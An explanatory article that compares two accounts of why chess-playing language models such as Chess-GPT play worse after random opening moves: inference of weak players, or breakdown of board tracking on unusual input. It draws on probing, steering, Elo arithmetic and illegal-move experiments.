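# Why chess-playing language models play worse after corrupted game histories: skill inference or distribution shift

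## Chess move predictors and the drop in play after random moves

A chess-playing language model is a neural network that learned chess by predicting how written records of games continue. A program gives it the moves so far and plays the move the model writes next. These models can compete with casual players in ordinary games, but they play much worse when an experimenter inserts random, absurd or losing moves earlier in the game, even though those moves are all legal.

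There are two main explanations. One is skill inference, in which the model uses past moves to estimate how strong the players are, so after a run of absurd moves it predicts the moves of weak players. The other is distribution shift, in which the game is so unlike the games in the training data that the model's computation breaks down. If skill inference is right, the model can still find good moves in these games but outputs worse ones because they are more likely to come next, whereas under distribution shift it can no longer find the good moves.

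The discussion began with experiments from 2023 and early 2024. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen (2024) says two results led him to train his own chess model. First, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general text model from OpenAI, played chess at a rating of about 1,800. Second, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a small model that predicted moves in the board game Othello represented the board position in its internal state. They got this result only with a model trained on computer-generated games of random legal moves, and the same methods worked poorly on a model trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that 132,921 human games were too few, and turned to chess, where billions of games are free to download.

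### What a move predictor learns

A move predictor is a model trained only to predict the next move, or the next character of the game record, in recorded games. During training it reads a game up to some point and assigns a probability to each character that might follow. The training procedure looks up the character that did follow and adjusts the network to make that character more probable next time. In symbols, it reduces the loss

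$$L = -\sum_t \log p(c_t \mid c_1, \dots, c_{t-1})$$

where $c_t$ is the character at place $t$ in the record. Nothing in this formula depends on who won or on whether a move was any good. Suppose that in some position the best move is a quiet retreat, and seven players in ten grab a pawn and lose a rook for it. The lowest loss goes to a model that puts 70 percent on the pawn. Good moves come out of such a model to the extent that the people in its data played them, and so do mistakes. Nicholas Carlini, who connected GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct to the chess site Lichess in 2023, shows a game in which it reached a strong position and then gave up a rook on move 21 for an attack on the king that did not work. What interested him most was how human this looked.

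The records are in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a text format that lists a game's moves in order. For example, "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" means that White moved a pawn to the square e4, Black moved a pawn to e5, and White moved a knight (N) to f3. Each move normally gives the kind of piece and the square it lands on, but not where the other pieces stand, so a reader has to replay the game from the first move to know the position. A model that receives only this text also has to work out the position from the moves, and this internal computation is called board tracking.

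Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, describes the two models that people usually mean by Chess-GPT. The smaller has 8 layers and 25 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million. Both started with random weights and no knowledge of the rules, and learned from the same 16 million games from Lichess. They read PGN one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 32 characters, and can take in at most 1,023 characters, or roughly 92 turns (a turn is one move by White and one by Black). The database included the players' ratings, but the models' input did not, so any estimate of skill has to come from the moves.

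In normal play, 99.8 percent of the larger model's moves and 99.6 percent of the smaller model's were legal. Memorization cannot explain this, since by the tenth turn none of the 100 games Karvonen checked still matched a game in the training data. A new sequence of moves therefore does not in itself ruin the model's play. If unfamiliarity explains the drop after random moves, those games must be unfamiliar in some stronger sense than being absent from the training data.

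### Ratings and the opponent

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength. Only differences between ratings carry meaning: if player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has $R_B$, the expected score of A, with a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 50 percent. A 200-point lead raises a player's expected score to about 76 percent, and a 400-point lead raises it to about 91 percent. Inverting the formula converts a score $E$ against an opponent into a rating difference of $400 \log_{10}\frac{E}{1-E}$. This helps when comparing scores near 0 or 100 percent, where small differences in percentage can reflect large differences in performance.

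Karvonen's opponent was Stockfish 16, a free chess engine that is far stronger than any human at full power. Its strength can be set by level, and he used level 0, the weakest. The Stockfish developers rate that level at 1,320 Elo when it has 120 seconds a move. Karvonen gave it a tenth of a second a move in his first tests and estimated its rating at about 1,300, because he found that cutting its thinking time a hundredfold weakened level 0 very little. Stockfish is also a useful yardstick because it chooses its move from the current position, so earlier random moves do not lead it to play as if the players were weak.

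The models have two sets of baseline scores against Stockfish. When Stockfish was limited by time, the larger model scored 64 percent and the smaller 46 percent. For the experiments with random moves, Karvonen limited Stockfish to searching 100,000 positions per move, which took less time and made the results less dependent on the computer. The baselines were then 69.6 and 49.6 percent, and these are the ones to compare with the scores after random moves. On the scale where Stockfish level 0 is rated 1,300, the 69.6 percent score implies a rating somewhere above 1,400 for the larger model. Karvonen gives a round figure of 1,500 for his best model. The players in the training games averaged 1,690 on Lichess. Ratings from different pools of players are not exactly comparable, but the models seem to be weaker than the people they learned from.

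### Reading and changing a model's internal state

Chess-GPT computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it turns the input text into a prediction. It is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and its layers share a running total called the residual stream. At every character of the game, this is a list of 512 numbers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The last layer's total determines the probabilities for the next character. Any information from early in the game that affects the prediction has to pass through these numbers, so they are the natural place to look for it.

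The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from the activations. To find out what stands on a given square, Karvonen's probe multiplies the 512 activations by a table of weights to get 13 scores, one for an empty square and one for each of the 12 combinations of piece and colour. It converts the scores to probabilities and picks the highest. Each square has a separate probe at each layer. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, and the position is not a weighted sum of the characters in the text, so high accuracy indicates that the network itself worked out the position.

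Karvonen's best probe on the larger model got 99.6 percent of squares right in ordinary games it had not seen before. The baseline is the same probe on an untrained copy of the model with random weights, which still got 74.7 percent because much of a chessboard is easy to guess. A probe also shows only that information is present in the network, not that the network uses it.

Steering addresses that second matter. The experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers $v$, a direction in the activations, to the residual stream $x$ while the model runs:

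$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses it. If the push changes the model's moves the way a change in the property would, the direction has a causal role. Karvonen built a direction for playing strength, the skill vector, in two ways. The first was to subtract the skill probe's weights for "weak" from its weights for "strong". The second was to average the activations between turns 25 and 35 over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and take the difference. The second worked slightly better. Karvonen's post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* (2024) reports that too small a factor had no effect and too large a one made the model produce random characters.

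### The drop after a random opening

To test how well Chess-GPT plays in games very unlike its training data, Karvonen started games with 20 randomly chosen legal moves, then had the model play on against Stockfish. He ran 5,000 of these random-opening games for each model, and another 5,000 from the normal starting position. The percentages below are Karvonen's, and the rating differences are calculated using the Elo formula.

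| Model | Score, normal start | Rating difference to Stockfish | Score, random opening | Rating difference to Stockfish | Fall in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | 69.6% | +144 | 16.7% | −279 | 423 |
| 25 million parameters | 49.6% | −3 | 15.7% | −292 | 289 |

A fall of about 420 rating points is large. A player rated that far above an opponent can expect to score about 92 points in 100 games. Chance explains almost none of the fall, because with 5,000 games the margin of error on each score is just over one percentage point.

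A larger role for chance does not explain the drop in play either. Random moves leave one side a queen or a rook ahead on many boards before either player chooses a move, and the stronger player then wins less often than usual. This would pull scores towards 50 percent, but the larger model's score fell from well above 50 percent to far below it. The smaller model's score started at almost exactly 50 percent and would have stayed there if chance were the explanation.

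Random openings also nearly erased the gap between the two models. The larger model, which has 25 million more parameters, was about 147 rating points stronger than the smaller one from the normal starting position, but only about 13 points stronger after a random opening. This result is consistent with either explanation. If both models are imitating weak players, they will play about equally badly, and they may also do so if the positions are too unlike their training data for them to play well.

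Karvonen does not specify whether "20 random moves" means 20 by each side or 20 in all, but he very likely meant ten by each side. Elsewhere in the paper he equates the tenth turn with "20 total moves". A notebook in his public analysis code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, also sorts result files by whether their names contain "10_random_moves" or "_0_random_moves", which matches the paper's two settings if the file names count turns. After ten random moves by each side, the game is still at a stage where human players would be finishing their opening, and the model has most of its 92 turns left.

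The paper's "win rate" counts a draw as half a win, so 16.7 percent does not mean that the larger model won one game in six. Karvonen stopped games after 90 turns and gave the win to a side if Stockfish judged it to be ahead by more than 100 centipawns, the equivalent of one pawn.

He does not say in the paper what happened when a model produced an illegal move, or how often models failed to find a legal move after random openings. The notebook has a column for games in which a player failed to find one, but the line that would have removed those games from the average is switched off, so they appear to have counted, presumably as losses. A model whose moves are legal 99.8 percent of the time has about an 8 percent chance of at least one illegal attempt in 40 moves, and at 98 percent the chance is 55 percent. Some of the drop in play might therefore come from forfeits rather than weaker moves,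 depending on how many attempts a model got before it forfeited.

### Two explanations

Karvonen proposed skill inference as the explanation. If a game begins with 20 random moves, the players are probably weak, so a model that predicts text well should continue with legal but weak moves. As evidence, he reported that a skill probe classified nearly all such games as low-skill, and that adding the skill vector recovered part of the lost score. He left open whether the rest of the drop was due to distribution shift, meaning that models generalise badly to games unlike those they were trained on, or to the crudeness of his method.

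Both explanations allow that a model that made a bad move could have played better, but under different conditions. If skill inference is right, the network can already produce the stronger move with this game history, and would do so if it estimated the players' skill to be higher. The bad move is in a sense a successful prediction of what people who play like this do next. If distribution shift is right, the same network might have found the stronger move had the position come with an ordinary history, and a network trained on more unusual games might have found it even with this one. This history causes an error in the network's computation, perhaps in tracking the board or perhaps in choosing a move on a board it has tracked correctly, and a higher estimate of the players' skill would not fix that error.

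Both explanations can be true of the same game. After ten turns of random moves, a model may assign high probability to blunders because the players seem weak. It may also have a bishop on the wrong square in its internal board, so that even its best attempt at a strong move would be poor. In that case the 420-point drop is the sum of two losses, and the question is how large each one is.

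## The case that the model infers a weak player

The skill-inference explanation predates Chess-GPT. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved fewer chess puzzles after a bizarre sequence of moves than after a normal one. He suggested that the model might infer from the bizarre moves that both players were lower-rated. Karvonen later gave the same explanation for weaker play after random openings.

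A model trained to predict the moves of unknown players will do better if it can tell from the moves so far how good those players are, and Chess-GPT's only input was the moves.

### A mixture of players

Imagine an ideal predictor, with unlimited data and computing power. Let $h$ be the history of moves, $b$ the board they lead to, $s$ the skill of the player to move, and $m$ the next move. The ideal prediction is then

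$$P(m \mid h) = \sum_s P(m \mid b, s)\, P(s \mid h)$$

Here $P(m \mid b, s)$ is how often players of skill $s$ make the move $m$ on board $b$, and $P(s \mid h)$ is the probability that the player has skill $s$ given the move history $h$. The prediction is an average of what players at each skill level would do, weighted by $P(s \mid h)$. Two histories that lead to the same board can give different predictions only if they give different weights to the skill levels.

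The weights come from Bayes' rule:

$$P(s \mid h) \propto P(s) \prod_i P(m_i \mid b_i, s)$$

where $P(s)$ is the share of players with skill $s$ in the training games, and $m_i$ is the move the player made on board $b_i$. A skill level gains weight when the player makes a move that is more common at that level than at the others.

The formula assumes that once the board and the skill are known, earlier moves give no further information about the next one. This is a useful simplification, though not quite true of people. The claim is that training pushes Chess-GPT's output towards the mixture because no other prediction from the same history has a lower average loss. The network need not do this calculation step by step.

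### Two blunders in ten moves

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Real blunder rates depend on how a study defines a blunder, on the time limit and on how difficult the positions are. Suppose half of all players are strong and blunder on 2 percent of their moves, and the other half are weak and blunder on 10 percent. Each blunder multiplies the odds that a player is weak by 0.10/0.02, which is 5. Each clean move multiplies them by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. After two blunders in ten moves, the odds are

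$$\left(\frac{0.10}{0.02}\right)^2 \left(\frac{0.90}{0.98}\right)^8 \approx 12.6$$

to 1 in favour of "weak". The table gives the same calculation for other histories.

| Moves so far | Odds, weak to strong | Chance the player is weak | Predicted chance that the next move is a blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | 6.0% |
| 10 moves, no blunders | 0.43 to 1 | 30% | 4.4% |
| 10 moves, 1 blunder | 2.3 to 1 | 70% | 7.6% |
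| 10 moves, 2 blunders | 12.6 to 1 | 93% | 9.4% |
| 10 moves, 5 blunders | about 2,000 to 1 | 99.95% | 10.0% |
| 10 moves, 2 blunders, then 30 clean moves | about 1 to 1 | 50% | 6.0% |
| 10 moves, 5 blunders, then 30 clean moves | about 160 to 1 | 99.4% | 9.9% |

Blunders count for much more than clean moves, because even weak players make clean moves most of the time. One blunder cancels out about 19 clean moves, and after two blunders in ten moves, it takes about another 30 clean moves to return the odds to even. However bad the history is, the predicted blunder rate never exceeds 10 percent, because it is an average of the blunder rates assumed for each type of player, and the highest of those is 10 percent.

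In this example, knowing for certain which type of player is moving would lower the average loss by about 7 percent when predicting whether the next move is a blunder. Training would therefore give a network a modest reward for estimating skill, but on nearly every move of 16 million training games.

### What should follow a random opening

If Chess-GPT works roughly like this, its moves after a random opening should still be legal. Lichess does not accept illegal moves, so the game records contain none from players at any level, and shifting weight between skill levels cannot make the model play more of them. More illegal moves would point to some other problem, such as an error in board tracking.

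If the model infers a weak player, its bad moves should also be typical of weak humans, such as taking a defended pawn or missing a fork. Hardly anyone picks moves at random, so even a model that imitated only the weakest players in its data would not continue a random opening with more random moves.

The model's strength should therefore have a floor near the level of those weakest players. Karvonen's results are compatible with this. After a random opening, the larger model performed about 280 rating points below Stockfish level 0, which puts it near 1,020 if level 0 is at 1,300. Lichess has plenty of players at that level. For *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) trained a model to predict human moves on 117 million Lichess games from 2024, and in 12 percent of them both players were rated under 1,100. The two rating scales differ, so this is only a rough check.

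Recovery should be slow, and slower after a worse opening. In the example, raising the number of blunders in ten moves from two to five barely changes the next prediction, but it raises the number of clean moves needed to return to even odds from 30 to about 90. After ten random turns, Chess-GPT has room for only about 82 more, so its play might not recover before the game ends.

How weak the play looks also depends on how a program picks a move from the model's probabilities. If it samples in proportion to them, a predicted blunder rate of 10 percent produces blunders on 10 percent of moves. If it always takes the most probable move, many blunders disappear, because weak players often agree on the good move and make different bad ones. A low skill estimate then hurts play only when it makes a bad move the most probable one. Tarun Kumar S found that Otter predicts too few blunders, and attributes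 this to how rarely blunders occur in the data.

*Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which models outperformed every player in their training data. This is a difficulty for skill inference, since a model that imitates weak players should then play somewhat better than those players. However, the paper's own results suggest that the skill of the players in the data still matters a good deal. Frisoni and colleagues took small chess language models trained on players rated below 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500, trained them further on grandmasters' games, and had them always play the move they gave the highest probability. The higher the original rating limit, the better the models did against Stockfish, even though all of them had later trained on the same grandmaster games.

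### Why the opponent's blunders count

The formula above uses only the moves of the player whose turn it is, but the opponent's moves are evidence too, because chess sites pair players of similar strength. Tarun Kumar S gives the number of training games for every pairing of 11 rating bands, most of them 100 points wide. Both players were in the same band in 66 percent of the games, and in the same or neighbouring bands in 97 percent. A blunder by either player therefore makes it more likely that both are weak.

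Suppose that in the example nine games in ten are between players of the same type, and that only the opponent has moved so far, with two blunders in ten moves. The odds that the player to move is weak become

$$\frac{0.9 \times 12.6 + 0.1}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 12.6} \approx 5.3$$

to 1. This is less than the 12.6 to 1 from the player's own blunders, and no number of blunders by the opponent can take it past 9 to 1, because one game in ten is between players of different types. In a random opening both sides make random moves, so the two kinds of evidence add up.

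Stockfish also keeps making mistakes after the random moves stop, because its lower levels sometimes choose a worse move by design, as Frisoni and colleagues explain. It makes these mistakes in games from the normal starting position too, so they cannot explain the drop in Karvonen's experiment, but they would slow any recovery.

### How much the moves reveal about skill

Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, built a system that does explicitly what Chess-GPT does under the skill-inference explanation. It estimates the players' skill from the moves so far and then predicts a move for that skill. They sorted Lichess games into seven groups by the players' average rating, from 1,000 and below to 2,250 and above, and trained a separate n-gram model on each group. Each model predicts the next move by counting what followed the last four moves in its training games.

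For a new game, the system adds up $-\log p$ over the moves for each group's model, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the move played, and picks the group with the lowest total. This is Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities, except that the system keeps only the most probable group instead of averaging over all seven.

A very simple model picked the right skill group 31.7 percent of the time from the first eight moves by each side. Guessing would be right 14.3 percent of the time. So even a very simple model can extract a little information about skill from the start of a game.

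With 100 half-moves, accuracy fell to 26.8 percent. More moves should not make an ideal predictor less accurate, so the fault must lie in the models. Accuracy fell most at the two ends of the scale, from 37.2 to 22.3 percent for the weakest group and from 43.3 to 15.3 percent for the strongest. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because novices play erratically and experts depart from common patterns. Another likely reason is that their models have no access to the board, and the same four moves can be good in one game and a blunder in another. Chess-GPT tracks the board and can use the whole game, so it may well estimate skill much more accurately.

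### Joke openings and other hidden causes

A game's history can reveal more than the players' skill. Carlini gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct a game record that listed Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. The moves were 1.e4 e5 2.Ke2, a joke opening called the Bongcloud in which White brings the king out on the second move. The model replied 2...Ke7, which copies the joke as Black and is one of the worst moves available. Carlini guessed that people who play the Bongcloud are usually not playing seriously, and that their opponents tend to answer in kind, as happened in a real game between Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura.

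An estimate of low skill does not easily explain this, because the prompt gave both players elite ratings and some of the world's best players play this line. If the model inferred anything, it inferred that the game was not serious. The example suggests that a history can lead a model to play terrible moves for reasons unrelated to ability.

This is only one example, though, and the opening is so famous that the model may have memorized the reply. Carlini also thought that the ratings in his prompts made little difference, although he did not test this. If he is right, the reply does not show that the history overrode the ratings, because the ratings already had little influence.

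The mixture can cover such cases if $s$ stands for everything hidden that affects a player's moves, including how seriously they are playing, how much time they have left and whether they have just made an upsetting mistake. Skill stays the same for the whole game, while a joke may be over in a few moves. Time pressure builds towards the end, and the effect of a mistake on a player's mood may fade. Tarun Kumar S built Otter partly on the idea that a player who has just blundered thinks differently from one who is slowly building an advantage, though his experiments do not isolate this effect. They do show that giving Otter the time limit and the remaining clock time raised its accuracy by 2.38 percentage points beyond the gain from the history.

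After a random opening, Chess-GPT is unlikely to infer time pressure, since the bad moves begin on the first turn. It could plausibly infer that the game isn't serious. It might then predict bad moves without estimating the players' skill as low, and pushing its activations towards "strong player" would not fully fix that. This may be one reason why steering with the skill vector recovered only part of the lost score.

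### What history adds when the rating is known

If skill were the only hidden cause, a model given the players' ratings would gain little from the history. Two papers from 2026 tested this on ordinary human games. They measured accuracy as the share of positions in which the model's most probable move matched the human's.

Tarun Kumar S compared versions of Otter on 1.1 million positions. The version without history received the board and both players' ratings, and got 47.61 percent right. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.85 percent, with a gain of between 5.0 and 5.4 points in every rating band. Both versions had the ratings, so working out the players' ratings cannot by itself explain the gain.

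However, the version of Otter without history was a weak baseline. Maia 2, an earlier model that also uses only the board and the ratings, has a reported accuracy of 53.25 percent, 5.64 points higher. Even with history added, Otter did not reach that figure until it also had the clock data. Maia 2's score casts doubt on Tarun Kumar S's conclusion that ignoring history is the main limit on models of this kind, although the two models had different training and test games. Some of the 5.24-point gain may come from history making up for a network that was not very good at interpreting the board.

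*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with a stronger baseline. The same 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3 was trained with different numbers of earlier positions as input, always with both players' ratings. It predicted 54.0 percent of moves correctly with no earlier positions and 55.4 percent with either 7 or 31. The gain of 1.4 points is about a quarter of Otter's. The test positions exclude the first ten moves of each game and everything after a player first has less than 30 seconds left, so memorized openings and severe time pressure probably explain little of the gain.

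Monroe and colleagues found that the gain shrank steadily as players' ratings rose, unlike the even gain in Otter. They think history probably helps by giving information about the player, but they did not test this.

In both models, most of the benefit of the move history came from the most recent moves. Otter predicted 54.03 percent of moves correctly with the last five moves, 54.95 percent with ten and 55.23 percent with twenty, all with clock data. A steady trait such as skill should become clearer over a long history, so the information that history adds once the rating is known seems to be mostly short-lived, and might be the plan a player is following or a threat they have overlooked. The simplifying assumption in the mixture formula therefore does not hold, because the board and the rating are not enough to predict a human move as well as possible. Longer histories should help Chess-GPT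 more, since it has no ratings.

These results support the idea that the game history helps a model predict moves. Both papers used only real human games, so they do not show how a model responds to a corrupted history.

Frisoni and colleagues (2026) write that weak or implausible moves bias a language model's predictions towards lower-quality continuations, and that strong play has the opposite effect. They make this claim in their review of earlier work, just after citing Carlini's puzzles. They did not vary the quality of the history in their own experiments, so their paper adds no new evidence for the claim. Carlini had offered it as one of two possible explanations, the other being that the strange moves had broken the model's internal picture of the board.

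### When an experimenter inserts the blunder

In a recorded game, a blunder is evidence about the player who made it. In a random opening, a random number generator picks the moves, so they are not evidence about anyone's skill. This is the difference between observing an event and causing it. If $\text{do}(m)$ means that an experimenter forces the move $m$ whatever the player's skill, then

$$P(s \mid \text{do}(m)) = P(s), \qquad \text{whereas} \qquad P(s \mid m) \propto P(m \mid s)\, P(s)$$

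PGN has no way to mark a move as inserted, and the ordinary games the model was trained on contain no inserted moves, so it treats an inserted blunder like any other. In the example, two inserted blunders in ten moves would raise its odds that the player is weak to 12.6 to 1, although the correct odds for whoever plays next are still even. The model's odds would be right for a real game record and are wrong here only because the input leaves out how the moves were chosen.

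The model's own moves also become evidence once a program adds them to the game record. In the example, the predicted blunder rate at the start of a game is 6 percent. If the model blunders on its first move, the odds rise to 5 to 1 in favour of a weak player, and the predicted rate for the next move rises to 8.7 percent. A clean first move is far more common and lowers the rate slightly, to 5.8 percent, so the average over many games stays at 6 percent if the program samples from the ideal mixture. Some games drift towards weak play and others towards strong play, as they do in the training data. Inserted blunders do raise the average, because they are much more frequent than the model predicts and nearly all of them push the estimate towards "weak".

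The case is weak because it relies on an ideal predictor. Training pushes a real network towards the mixture only on histories like those in its data, and almost no one plays ten turns of random moves. Such moves are improbable at every skill level, so the skill estimate depends on ratios of very small probabilities. If weak players make a certain absurd move once in 1,000 games and strong players once in 10,000, the move is ten-to-one evidence for a weak player, but the network has few examples from which to learn either rate. Karvonen's skill probe labelled 99.4 percent of random-opening games as low-skill, as one would expect with an ideal predictor. It is less certain that a network so far from its training data can still predict a weak player's next move.

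## The case that the input is out of distribution

If Chess-GPT plays worse after a random opening because of distribution shift, some method that works for it in ordinary games must give wrong results in games with random openings. The method most likely to fail is board tracking.

### Rebuilding the board from the moves

The model has to reconstruct the position from the moves, and Carlini pointed out that it has to go back through the entire game for each new move.

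An ordinary chess program works out the position by starting from the initial setup and updating it one move at a time. Chess-GPT can't do quite the same. Each layer of a transformer can use only what the layers below it computed at the current character and earlier ones, so the network can carry out at most one dependent step per layer, or 8 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. A game of ten turns has 20 moves. The network therefore has to process many moves at once, which favours shortcuts that usually give the right position without following every piece.

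One possible shortcut is to treat a knight that lands on f3 early in the game as having come from g1. PGN gives only the landing square, and in ordinary openings the shortcut is nearly always right. But if White's random moves take the knight from g1 to f3, on to d4, and back to f3, the shortcut clears g1, which was already empty, and leaves a phantom knight on d4. The error can then spread. If White's other knight later goes from c3 to b5, the record shows only "Nb5", a move the phantom could also have made. A network that clears d4 instead of c3 now has a phantom on c3.

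This example is made up, and Chess-GPT may handle returning knights perfectly well. But even a low error rate adds up over a game. If each half-move (a move by one side) introduces an error with probability $\varepsilon$, and the network never corrects one, the chance of at least one error after $n$ half-moves is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 percent, this is 2 percent after 20 half-moves and 6 percent after 60. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 percent, the figures are 18 and 45 percent. A real network can do better, because later moves often reveal where a piece stood.

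The network could also track the board correctly and still choose a bad move. It learned which moves are good mostly from positions with developed pieces and sheltered kings, and what it learned may be of little use when both kings are in the middle of the board on turn ten.

### What a breakdown predicts

If board tracking fails, the model should make more illegal moves, and many of its bad moves should make sense on a slightly different board. For example, if the model wrongly places a knight on d4, it might try to move that knight, or leave a pawn undefended because the knight seems to protect it. An experimenter could test this by checking how often relocating a single piece would make an illegal move legal or a bad move good.

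The model's probabilities should also be flatter, since a network that has lost track of the position has less basis for preferring one move. The usual measure is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_m p(m) \log p(m)$$

where $p(m)$ is the probability of move $m$, and a higher value means a flatter spread. This is a weak test. Skill inference probably predicts some flattening too, because weak players tend to disagree more about what to play, and neural networks can be very confident on unfamiliar inputs and still be wrong.

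The kind of error the model makes is more informative. Weak players make many kinds of mistakes, but they don't normally play as if a bishop were still on a square it left five turns ago. If players at every rating rarely made the model's errors, imitation of weak players would be a poor explanation for them.

A breakdown could also make the model play worse than the weakest players. As the number of random moves grows, its strength could keep falling until it plays no better than a random mover or loses by making illegal moves. Karvonen's result of about 1,020 for the larger model doesn't show whether this happens, because it comes from a single length of random opening.

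### Illegal moves after random openings

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested legality almost directly. They trained a move predictor with 86 million parameters on the Lichess games that Karvonen used. Their notation gives the square each piece leaves as well as the one it lands on, which makes board tracking easier than in PGN. The model took over as Black after random openings of three lengths, 1,000 of each, and always played its most probable move. A game counted as a failure if the model made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game had ended.

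| How White chose its moves | After 10 half-moves from a real game | After 20 random half-moves | After 40 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| The model's own most probable legal move | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| The move most likely to provoke an illegal reply | about 38.5% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |

When White played at random, failures rose with every increase in the length of the opening and did not level off. Skill inference does not predict illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model has not learned the rules in a general form. They think it looks reliable in ordinary games because it gives most of its probability to a few sensible moves, which keep the game in familiar positions. They also trained a version to output the board along with the next move. This version failed in 34.3 percent of games after 60 random half-moves,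 compared with 49.5 percent for the original, which suggests that poor board tracking causes some of the failures.

However, many of the failures may not be illegal moves. About 70 percent of the training games end early, usually when a player resigns after a blunder. A model that predicts the end of the game after White blunders away a queen is imitating human players, which fits skill inference well. After openings from real games, illegal moves made up 4.9 percentage points of the 10.7 percent failure rate against a random White, and only 3.0 points of the 28.7 percent rate when White played the model's own choices. The proportions may differ after random openings.

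The second row of the table is also the closest to Karvonen's experiment, because Stockfish's moves, even at level 0, are much more sensible than random ones. In that row, failures were less common after 20 random half-moves than after an ordinary opening. Evidence that legal play breaks down therefore comes mainly from games where strange moves continue or where an opponent looks for the model's weak spots. The evidence is much weaker for games that return to normal after ten turns.

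A lack of suitable training examples can make a network play illegal moves even when its input gives it no player's skill to infer. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained small models on pairs of a position and its best move, with no game history. One model learned from 13.3 million puzzle positions, and 98.5 percent of its moves in new checkmate puzzles were legal. Another learned from 54,681 positions in games played by Stockfish, and only 28.3 percent of its moves in the same puzzles were legal. Tang attributes the gap to the kinds of positions in the training data, but the second model had less than a two-hundredth as many positions and a twentieth of the training, so the amount of data may explain much of it. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that general language models also make more illegal moves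 in positions with randomly placed pieces.

### The missing check sign

The clearest example of a shortcut in Chess-GPT involves the plus sign that PGN puts after a move that gives check. The sign is redundant, because the position already shows whether the king is under attack. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg took positions where White was in check and deleted the plus sign from Black's last move, so that "Nd4+" became "Nd4". The probability that the 8-layer model would reply with a legal move fell from about 100 percent to 60 percent. The work was a five-day project at the end of a training course called ARENA, and they warn that their code may contain bugs.

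The model can detect these checks from the moves. When Kutasov and Steinberg cut the record off just before a plus sign, it predicted the sign about 97 percent of the time. On the next turn, however, it relied heavily on the written sign.

Kutasov and Steinberg also examined the network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activations into thousands of simpler components called features. Thirty of these features had been almost perfect indicators of check in earlier work. Without the plus sign that marks check, they were almost never active. When Kutasov and Steinberg activated them artificially, the model gave more probability to king moves, so the features affect its output. But the model still made more legal moves than the researchers would have expected if it ignored the check, so some information about the check must reach the output by another route.

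Yusuf's *Checking out models* describes a follow-up by four participants in an Oxford bootcamp on AI alignment. When they removed the plus sign, the share of the model's moves that were legal fell from 99.3 to 57.6 percent. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on 10,000 games with every plus sign deleted.

| Model | Legal moves in check, with "+" | Legal moves in check, without "+" |
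|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 57.6% |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 games without "+" | 97.9% | 92.2% |

The model recovered after training on the unusual input, as one would expect if the problem was a breakdown. The extra training used fewer than one game for every thousand in the original training set, which suggests that the network already did most of the necessary computation. Yusuf concludes that the original model does not detect that it is in check without the sign. This is too strong, because the model reliably predicted the sign in Kutasov and Steinberg's test.

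The bootcamp's other results are a reason for some caution. Removing the "x" that marks a capture lowered legal moves from 99.1 to 89.6 percent, but after fine-tuning without the "x", the model stayed below 50 percent whether or not the sign was present. The fine-tuning may therefore have damaged the model. The result for the plus sign is more believable because the fine-tuned model remained almost as good as before on normal records.

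Removing a plus sign changes the notation but not the moves people chose, so it gives the model no new evidence that the players are weaker. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Chess-GPT can break down for reasons unrelated to skill. It is less informative about random openings, where the notation is correct and only the moves are strange.

In the training data, every move that gives check has a plus sign, so deleting the sign falsely indicates that there is no check. A random opening is also unusual, but the record of it is accurate. Extending the plus-sign result to random openings therefore requires assuming that Chess-GPT relies on habits in how people move their pieces about as heavily as on fixed rules of notation. That is plausible, given how regular most openings are, but the plus-sign experiments did not test it.

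### Limiting access to the history

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal and colleagues (2022) tested how much a network needs the full list of moves. They trained 12-layer transformers on three sets of high-quality games. In the test, the network received the first 51 to 100 half-moves of a new game and the square of the piece that moved next, and had to name a square where that piece could legally land. Some networks could attend to the whole game, while in others each layer could attend only to the last 50 tokens, or about 25 half-moves.

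| Training games | Legal answers, full history | Legal answers, 50-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 69.5% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 95.8% |

Which moves are legal in chess depends almost entirely on the current position. These networks had to reconstruct that position from the game's history, so early moves stay relevant for the whole game. If a random opening leads a network to misplace a rook on turn six, it may still have the rook in the wrong place on turn forty.

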